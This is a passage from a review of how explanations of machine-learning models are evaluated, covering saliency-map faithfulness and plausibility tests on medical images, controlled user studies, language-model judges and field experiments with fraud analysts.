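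XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions, was the only saliency method that significantly beat the average mask on either dataset. A heatmap can therefore agree fairly well with the areas experts mark just because a disease tends to appear in the same places.

XRAI nevertheless failed the randomization test on both datasets. After Arun and colleagues randomized every layer, its maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two different X-rays resembled each other. Guided Backpropagation passed, although it had failed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, who used a different standard for passing. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) tested saliency methods against four trustworthiness criteria, using models for bone and joint diagnoses. XRAI passed the sensitivity test, but again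 no method met all four.

Arun and colleagues also measured repeatability, the similarity between maps from two separately trained networks of the same design, and reproducibility, the similarity between maps from two different designs. On a scale where 1 means identical, XRAI had the highest repeatability, at 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, and SmoothGrad had the lowest, at 0.176 and 0.270. XRAI also had the highest reproducibility, at 0.487 and 0.754. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found low repeatability in glaucoma diagnosis too, with median correlations generally between 0 and 0.25 for two of its network designs.

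These figures are hard to interpret without the randomization test. XRAI's maps may be repeatable because they depend more on the X-ray than on the network. Low repeatability is as ambiguous as the low overlap scores in Elangovan and Ting's X-ray experiment. Arun and colleagues accept that explanations of different networks need not be the same.

### Grading melanoma maps by eye

Some experts judge the heatmaps directly instead of drawing outlines. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists examined 100 melanomas that a model had classified correctly. They graded each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry and for irregular borders, then graded the heatmaps on similar scales. Equal grades counted as total agreement and grades one step apart as partial agreement. For colour, they judged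 how well the heatmap matched the most abnormal areas.

Grad-CAM ranked first, with total or partial agreement in 93.6% of comparisons, but total agreement in only 40.0%. Partial agreement is easy to reach on a three-step scale. Two people who picked grades at random would agree totally 33% of the time and at least partially 78% of the time. For borders, the five techniques ranged from 33% to 39% for total agreement and from 79% to 91% for at least partial agreement. The chance levels are rough because real grades are not evenly spread, but they suggest little agreement on borders beyond chance.

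Some matches were coincidences. LIME had the most total agreement on asymmetry because its patchwork maps nearly always look asymmetric, as do most melanomas. Eigen-CAM had the most on colour because it tends to cover the lesion with a large rectangle. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues point out both problems, and the dermatologists ranked these two techniques last. The researchers had also removed most of the background before classification, so a map centred on the lesion is weak evidence that the model had learned to rely on that area.

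### The same comparison in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have not closed the gap. Luo and colleagues tested seven models that match images with text, using 12,601 cases and 36 findings. The best, CARZero, had a hit rate of 84% for pneumonia but only 6% for pneumothorax. As in the CheXlocalize study, small and diffuse findings were the hardest to locate. Models that recognized diseases better also located them better (R² = 0.92), which suggests agreement with experts partly measures the quality of the model. Nauta and colleagues report a similar warning that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable evaluates the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness.

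*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose explanations are known to be faithful, at least down to the level of patches. The network cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so each patch's score is its exact contribution to the answer. On CheXlocalize, these explanations had a hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on a standard network and 0.814 for radiologists. Low agreement with experts therefore does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

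The ranking also depended on which cases the comparison included. For correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM++ had the best IoU, at 0.238, against at most 0.168 for MedicalPatchNet. When Wienholt and colleagues also included false alarms and missed findings, MedicalPatchNet led, 0.069 to 0.054.

### Why a faithful map may have to look wrong

Wienholt and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R and every other X-ray carries an L. A network learns to classify the X-rays by the letter. An explanation method that correctly highlights the letter never highlights a fracture, so it scores worse than one that highlights random pieces of bone and sometimes includes a fracture. In a less extreme case, radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, but a model may need only its edges.

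According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), the general reason is that the expert's knowledge is independent of the model. This reason also applies to the husky's snow map.

*The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues that researchers should stop treating plausibility as the goal. A developer could train an explanation method to imitate experts' marks, and its maps would look right whatever the model was doing. Even if the maps stayed faithful to the model, making them match human reasons would force the model to decide as people do, which could make it less accurate.

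Their other main objection is that people tend to trust an answer when its explanation seems reasonable. If a method makes wrong answers look as reasonable as right ones, users can't tell which to reject. Jin and colleagues propose rewarding a method for how closely plausibility tracks correctness. Suppose a model gets 80 cases right and 20 wrong. Method A's maps have a plausibility of 0.9 in every case, while method B's have 0.7 for the right answers and 0.2 for the wrong ones. A has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.6, but only B helps users find the errors.

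This is a better test of usefulness than average plausibility is, but it doesn't test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional method, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, could do well on it. A faithful method could also do badly. If a model mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumour, a faithful map will highlight the shadow, which is where a radiologist would look too.

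### Checking an output against anatomy

Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility among their requirements because explanations that fit people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. Ease of acceptance is a weak reason, since people also accept convincing explanations that are false. A stronger reason is that doctors have to decide whether to believe a particular output, and known anatomy is one of the few things they can check it against.

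Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray that their model wrongly labelled as pneumothorax. All four explanation methods highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A radiologist who saw such a map would have good reason to doubt the label. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues likewise suggest that a map centred on irrelevant skin could mark a prediction to ignore. Such warnings work only if the method can produce implausible maps, so using agreement with experts in this way is compatible with Jin and colleagues' argument. Jin and colleagues also accept plausibility as a stand-in for how a person would judge an explanation.

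The largest recent test found that the warning rarely helps. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On part of CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's hit rates were 0.575 and 0.381, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

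They then tested whether implausible maps reveal wrong outputs. Their measure, enrichment, is the share of the attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image the chest occupies. If 80% of the attribution falls in a chest that fills half the image, enrichment is 1.6. For the convolutional network, typical enrichment was about the same for correct alarms and false alarms. Adding enrichment to the model's own confidence never raised the AUROC for error detection by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi it made detection worse, because the relation between enrichment and correctness was the reverse of the one at the training hospital.

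Confidence alone was more useful than enrichment for filtering out false positives. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

However, enrichment is a crude version of what a radiologist does. A map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as plausible, and no radiologists read the maps in this study. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a simple automatic alarm than against a careful check by an expert.

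For anyone who only wants to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate it, which beat every saliency method in their tests. Its outline would show the radiologist where to check but would not explain why a separate classifier had reported the disease.

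## Controlled experiments with people

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could flag wrong outputs, without having people look at them. To find out what an explanation does for people, researchers have to show it to them and record what they do next.

### What the experiments measure

Experiments measure understanding most directly by asking people to predict the model's output for a new input, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who has learned that the husky classifier relies on snow should answer "wolf" for a husky in snow. If the explanation stays on screen during the test, it can reveal the answer. A heatmap that was red for every "wolf" output and blue for every "husky" output would let people predict perfectly without learning how the classifier works.

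In other experiments, people do the task themselves with the model's advice, and researchers score the final decisions. People can use the advice differently and still be equally accurate. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right. One doctor accepts every output and so gets 80 right. Another corrects 10 of the model's 20 errors but wrongly overrules it in 10 other cases, and also gets 80 right. An explanation that made the first doctor behave like the second would not change the accuracy. Many researchers therefore also report how often people agree with correct advice (100% for the first doctor and 87.5% for the second) and how often they replace wrong advice with the right answer, which is called error recovery (0% and 50%).

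These rates don't suit numerical estimates, which are rarely exactly right. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the model's error with the error of the person's first estimate. It counts reliance as appropriate if people move towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than theirs, and don't when it wasn't. Suppose a sonographer first puts a foetus at 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24, and settles on 23. If the true age is 25 weeks, the reliance was appropriate, but if it is 21 weeks, the sonographer relied on the model too much. A related measure, the weight of advice, divides the change in the person's estimate by the original gap between their estimate and the model's. Here it is 3/4 in both cases, because it measures how much people rely on the model and not whether they should.

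Researchers can also ask people how much they trust the model or how satisfied they are with the explanation. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 77 user studies of explanations for tabular and text data. Of these, 46 measured trust in the system, 31 measured understanding of the system, 22 measured satisfaction with the explanation, and only 20 measured performance on the task. The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which probably inflates the first two figures. Results are hard to compare because only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework that another paper in the review also used.

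Higher trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to deserve it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviews seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher perceived trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In a survey of pathologists, 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust.

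### What to compare an explanation with

In a common design, one group sees the model's output with an explanation and another group sees the output alone. If the first group does better, the content of the explanation may have helped, but people may also have looked at the case for longer or taken the model more seriously because it came with an explanation of any kind. In the copy-machine experiment that Sokol and Vogt cite, even an empty reason changed what people did.

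Experiments on explanations can include a placebo group, as drug trials do. This group sees a "placebic" explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. Comparing the placebo group with people who see only the model's output shows the effect of having any explanation, while comparing it with people who see the real explanation shows the effect of the content. For heatmaps, a suitable placebo is a map that doesn't depend on the model.

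Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations using chess puzzles. Online workers practised two tactics on up to ten puzzles, then solved up to five more without help. During practice, workers who made a wrong move were shown the recommended one. One group saw only the recommendation. The other two groups also saw an explanation, which was either empty, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or informative, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so solving one in two moves and 32 seconds earned 0.125.

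| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, people given empty explanations, which contained no useful information, scored significantly higher than people given no explanations. On the test puzzles, people given informative explanations scored significantly higher than the empty group, but not significantly higher than the group with no explanations. Whether the informative explanations appeared to work therefore depended on the comparison group.

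The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Shymanski and colleagues set out to show that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied, but satisfaction didn't differ significantly between their three groups. They suspect that the interface annoyed people by blurring the screen whenever an explanation appeared. They also infer from the similar ratings for empty and informative explanations that quality doesn't affect satisfaction, but with only 32 and 35 respondents, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. A small 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, which they summarize, supports the idea better, because empty explanations in a prototype nutrition app raised trust about as much as real ones.

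The test scores also call for some caution because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts, in which people gave up, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. The explanations may have affected who did so. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment is evidence about comparison groups, not about any explanation method.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

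Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with both a group without explanations and a placebo. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. The explanations appeared only with the images they studied, so participants could not read the answer off a heatmap during the test.

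Each person did one of three tasks in one of eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method, one saw no maps, and one saw maps of regions that stand out visually, which an algorithm computed without using the model.

The first task repeated the wolf and husky experiment with a classifier that relied on the background. Half of the predictions participants saw were wrong, so naming the animal correctly would match the model only half the time. In the second task, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third task used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of the predictions shown were wrong.

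The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps. For example, after the second round of training on wolves and huskies, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for those who had seen none, a ratio of 1.29. The table gives the overall ratio for each task. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over the group without maps.

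| Maps shown during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The wolf and husky results are strong evidence that attributions can teach people something true about a model. Participants had to apply what they had learned to new images, and placebo maps did not help, so the benefit must have come from the content of the attributions. The original experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues provided weaker evidence because it had no comparison group and asked about trust.

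Colin and colleagues also conclude that an uninformative map is worse than no map. Their data support this conclusion less well, because the placebo group did slightly better than the group without maps in the leaves task, and the groups in the fox task did not differ significantly.

None of the six methods helped in the fox task. The researchers' preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights the ears of both species, the reader still doesn't know whether the model distinguishes them by ear width, shape or colour. To support this, they compared the highlighted regions of the two classes in each task using a standard measure of visual similarity. The maps helped less when these regions were more alike, and similarity was high for every method in the fox task.

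This is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it, because the fox task was unusual in other ways. The model's mistakes may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. A direct test would be to tell people which property of the ears had mattered and check whether they then predicted the model's behavior better.

### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

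Colin and colleagues also tested whether more faithful methods were more useful. They measured faithfulness with a deletion test and found at best a weak relation to usefulness, and possibly a negative one. Some of the least useful methods on the wolf and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores. They concluded that faithfulness metrics predict usefulness poorly and may no longer be suitable for guiding the field.

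The comparison rests on 18 points (six methods in three tasks), and six of those come from the fox task, in which no method was useful. More importantly, a deletion score is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a hand-built network. The weak relation is therefore a reason not to choose a heatmap for users by its deletion score, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is irrelevant to them. Baer and colleagues controlled correctness directly and found that people understood a classifier less well when the explanations were badly wrong. The two results are compatible if an explanation has to be roughly right to be useful, but other qualities, such as readability, matter more beyond that point.

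*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap for Shapley values. Across 3,735 interactions between people and AI, standard metrics poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations and how confident they were in their decisions. Explanations could raise confidence without improving accuracy. Perceived clarity and confidence do not measure usefulness either, so a metric that fails to predict them may still measure faithfulness well.

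### Ten clinicians in three stages

Nicolson and colleagues separated the effect of a model's output from the effect of its explanation. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of foetuses from ultrasound images of the head. They judged the same 65 images three times, with at least a day between rounds. They worked first on their own, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation.

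The explanations came from a prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of images from its training data. It showed the clinicians the matching regions. Because the comparison is built into the model, the results may not apply to methods such as LIME, which explain models that are already trained.

Clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. Only the first drop was statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. Their appropriate reliance on the model rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not significant either.

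A non-significant result from ten people doesn't show that the explanations had no effect. Nicolson and colleagues compared the last two stages as if different people had taken part in each. They also list the change for every clinician, and a paired calculation from those changes gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study can't rule out either a worthwhile benefit or a small harm.

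The individual results varied widely. With explanations, six clinicians' errors fell, by up to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors rose, by up to 4.6 days. Some of this variation came from how closely people followed the model. One clinician's estimates were within the model's suggested range for 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another reported losing interest in the model because of the explanations and no longer looking at its estimates. This clinician's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Two clinicians agreed with the model on every image in both stages, and their errors hardly changed.

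For some clinicians, then, the explanations may mainly have changed how much they used the model rather than how well they judged a particular estimate. Because the model was so much more accurate than the clinicians, anything that persuaded them to follow it would improve their results, even an explanation with no content. If the model had been worse than the clinicians, the same persuasion would have increased their errors.

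The fixed order of the stages is another difficulty. Everyone saw explanations last, after doing the task twice, and no group repeated the second stage without explanations for comparison. Practice could account for some of the improvement, and the clinicians' results might have varied between stages anyway. Confidence rose slightly but significantly in the last stage, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that practice may explain the rise for some participants. Self-reported trust did not increase.

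Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that people could tell when explanations helped them. In the chess experiment, by contrast, people rated informative explanations no higher than empty ones, even though the informative ones led to better test scores. None of the background information collected before the last stage predicted who would benefit, but with only ten people, the study could probably have detected only a very strong predictor.

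The participants were qualified clinicians, but they were not doing their normal job. Sonographers usually measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and they have no training in judging age by appearance alone. That may have made them more willing to defer to the model.

### When written explanations help

Language models can accompany an answer with a written argument instead of a heatmap. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such arguments on two kinds of problem and found opposite results.

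The first experiment used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing a written explanation or an occlusion heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% on their own, 49.8% after the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation had not made them more accurate.

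In a second experiment, 100 students solved similar puzzles in separate groups. Those without help got 24.6% right, while the four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities for each option made no significant difference.

In the third experiment, 80 students received logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose ten questions, six that the AI had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly. A participant's accuracy is therefore 0.6 times their agreement with the AI's correct answers plus 0.4 times their error recovery.

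| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Explanations by the language model raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over the answer alone. Sixteen of those points came from accepting more of the correct answers and eight from correcting more of the wrong ones. The group that saw these explanations was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Comparison with the expert explanations shows that the benefit did not come just from having a text to read. The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, probably because of a copying error, so it is less certain that the difference in recovery is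 significant.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of support depends on the task. They suggest that a verbal argument fits a verbal problem, whereas readers have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. They point out that the AI systems, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities all differed between the experiments, so they can't say which difference mattered. All participants were students, with only 20 in each group.

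The LSAT result shows that written explanations can be useful, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful. A reader can compare an argument with the question and notice a gap in the logic, whether or not the language model used that argument to reach its answer. A reader can't check a pneumonia classifier's heatmap in the same way without already knowing what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

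However, readers don't always catch bad arguments. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations of a model's predictions were. The explanations made people rely more on the predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones. Decisions also took longer. Measuring only how often people followed the model would have made the explanations look successful.

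### Language models as judges of explanations

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have begun using language models to rate explanations instead. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of tabular models on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation helps someone take the right next step). The model took four roles, from software developer to end user, and produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.693 with human ratings.

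That figure comes from a small comparison in which 48 people rated explanations of predictions about whether one customer would leave a telecommunications company. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of four text explanations on each of the eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of human and machine averages.

A correlation across all 32 pairs mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities. In the main set of ratings, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 out of 7 for clarity but 2.89 for actionability. If people also find such explanations clear but of little practical help, a judge could correlate with their ratings without reading the explanations, by giving them all one fixed score for clarity and a lower one for actionability. To help choose between explanations, the judge has to rank them correctly on a single quality. The correlations within single qualities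 ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, where the judge almost reversed the human order. For faithfulness the correlation was 0.8, but a random ordering of four explanations would do at least that well one time in six.

These people rated explanations without making any decisions, so even perfect agreement with them would be little evidence about usefulness. Actionability is the quality closest to usefulness, and its reversed order is not encouraging, although that result also rests on only four explanations.

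The ratings also could not establish faithfulness, because neither the participants nor GPT-5.4 could run the model to see whether the listed features affected its output. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the judge's faithfulness ratings with a removal test for SHAP and LIME, and found a correlation of −0.127. The correlation with stability was much higher, at up to 0.749, but the researchers note that this may partly be because SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also received higher faithfulness ratings.

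The prompt also named the explanation method. By the paper's estimate, the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings, so the judge's ratings may have drawn on training data about SHAP and LIME. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend the tool for screening large numbers of explanations before studies with people, not as a replacement for those studies. Before using it for screening, researchers could give the judge invented scores labelled as SHAP values and check whether its faithfulness ratings fall.

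## Evidence from real tasks and deployed systems

Laboratory experiments usually simplify the task, and their participants lose little by making mistakes. Staff doing the job for real face time pressure, and some of their mistakes do far more harm than others. Two experiments with the Portuguese fraud-detection company Feedzai came close to real working conditions. The same three professional analysts took part in both, reviewing payments to one large online retailer.

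The retailer's system scores every payment for risk with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and sends most of the rest to an analyst. The analysts therefore see the cases where the model's predictions are least certain.

### A first experiment with fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave the analysts 1,300 past payments to accept or decline. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the payment's details, such as the shipping address. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the other 900, they saw the details, the score and an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter (also for decision trees). Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they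 raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

Jesus and colleagues chose the payments so that half were fraudulent. They treated differences as significant at the 10% level, which is more lenient than the usual 5%.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
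| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about chance level (p = 0.08). Adding explanations raised accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points, but none of these gains was significant, and accuracy remained lower than when analysts saw only the details.

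The analysts gave LIME the lowest ratings for helping them decide faster. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, while TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3%. Explanations that list nearly the same features every time give an analyst little information about a particular payment.

### A design closer to the job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with several changes. They kept the real 15% fraud rate among reviewed payments and used 500 payments for each condition. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two placebo conditions showed either random features or irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

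They also measured the cost of mistakes using percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. Based on past data and the analysts' advice, they assumed that approving a legitimate payment brings in four times its value, because customers return. They also assumed that rejecting a legitimate payment loses 0.8 times its value and that approving a fraudulent one costs three times its value.

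Suppose an analyst reviews four legitimate orders and one fraudulent one, each for $100. Perfect decisions would bring in $1,600. Any single mistake leaves accuracy at 80%, but rejecting a legitimate order loses $80, a regret of 5%, while approving the fraudulent one loses $300, a regret of about 19%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues counted escalated payments as correct but added ten minutes to the decision time for each.

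| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Seconds per payment | Accuracy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 1.6% |

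This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Regret did not differ significantly between any conditions, even when the researchers varied their assumptions about costs.

LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, so the choice of measure could have decided which method looked best. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because someone who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

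The decision times depend heavily on the ten-minute penalty for escalations. The score saved 28 seconds per payment, about 22 of them from fewer escalations. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds, about 6 from more escalations and 10 from longer reviews.

The analysts had about the same regret and accuracy with random features as with genuine explanations, so there is no sign that the content of the explanations helped. They rated the random features as poor information, and they felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. A survey of confidence would therefore have made the explanations look useful, although they did not measurably improve the decisions.

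The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from TreeSHAP. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' regret. A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that TreeSHAP could have lowered regret by about two percentage points or raised it by more than three. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, and at least some of them seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would at work, which may account for some of the delay.

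### Why the conclusions differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the first study, by Jesus and colleagues, as finding that explanations significantly improved accuracy, and they call their own conclusions drastically different. But Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two studies therefore agree on the main question, since neither showed that explanations improve decisions when analysts already have the score.

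The studies conflict on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Adjusting for the different fraud rates does not remove the conflict. If the analysts in the first study had made errors at the same rates with 15% fraud, their accuracy with the details alone would have been about 77%, close to the second study's 76.6%, but the score would still have lowered it to about 72%.

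The odd result is therefore the first study's score condition, which may be due to chance because it covered only 200 payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate impaired the analysts' judgement because they expected less fraud. This is plausible, since the analysts approved roughly three quarters or more of the payments in every condition, although half were fraudulent.

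Both studies at least included a condition with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize a well-known 2018 experiment for lacking one. In it, five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither, but the model's predictions could account for the whole improvement.

### Define the use, screen the methods, then test with users

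Ameet Talwalkar's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, which took part in the second fraud study, has proposed a workflow for planning such tests. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes its three steps:

1. Define a specific use together with the people who need the explanation. "Debug the model" is too vague, but "find out whether the model recognizes tennis rackets by looking for tennis players" can be tested.
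2. Choose explanation methods to compare, after checking that simpler tools, such as the model's confidence, are not enough.
3. Evaluate the methods, starting with cheap tests and ending with users.

For the tennis example, researchers would first test each method's faithfulness, because this can rule out bad methods with little effort. They would then train some models to rely on the players and others not to, and calculate whether the explanations distinguish the two groups. Finally, they would ask data scientists to use the explanations to pick out the faulty models.

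*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) recommends simulated users as another low-effort preliminary test. A simulated user is a model trained to do a person's task with the same information the person would have. Martin and colleagues tried this on the fraud data, training random forests on 1,000 payments and testing them on 500. Regret was between 7.1% and 10.3% with explanations and 9.7% without them. None of the differences were significant, which was also the case for the real analysts.

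This match only weakly supports the screen, because a test too insensitive to detect any difference would have matched too. The simulated users also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the original fraud score did. Martin and colleagues recommend simulated users only for choosing which methods to test on people. A simulated user can show whether an explanation contains usable information, but not whether a busy analyst will use it.

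### Highlighting the text instead of explaining the model

The group's other main example is peer review, in which conference organizers match submitted papers to reviewers. Software suggests reviewers by scoring how similar their publications are to the submitted paper. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested ways to help people make this kind of choice, using a stand-in task that needed no expertise.

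In one study, 271 online workers received a short summary and three news articles, each with a similarity score from a language model. The workers had three minutes to choose the article that the summary described. In twelve of the sixteen questions, the articles covered the same topic and differed only in details. Each worker saw one type of highlighting or none.

| Highlighted in the articles | Accuracy on hard questions |
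|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% |
| Words that raised or lowered the similarity score, according to SHAP | 35.2% |
| Key sentences chosen by a summarization program | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to those in the summary | 58.6% |

The most successful highlighting marked the three article sentences most similar to each summary sentence. It did not explain the model, because it ignored how the model calculated its score. It also reduced the average time on hard questions from 41.7 to 32.9 seconds. Most workers in every group with highlights found them helpful, even in the two groups that did worse than the workers without highlights.

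SHAP's explanations could have been perfectly faithful and still produced a poor result, because they would have directed people to the words behind a useless score. On the hard questions, the article with the highest score was correct only a third of the time, which is no better than picking one of the three at random.

The task also suited the winning method. Kim and colleagues edited the summaries where necessary so that each included a detail found in only one of the three articles. Highlighting similar sentences helps people find such a detail. Organizers choosing a reviewer have longer documents to read and may have several good options. Chen and Talwalkar planned tests in more realistic settings.

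### What to watch after release

A model's data, its software and its users' habits can change after release. Stefanowski warns that explanations can become outdated when the data change (concept drift). Most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data.

An explanation can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose a linear credit model adds 2 points for every €1,000 of income, and the average applicant earns €30,000. SHAP gives an applicant who earns €33,000 a score of +6 for income. If the average rises to €35,000, the score should be −4, but software that uses the old average will still show +6, wrongly suggesting that the applicant earns more than average.

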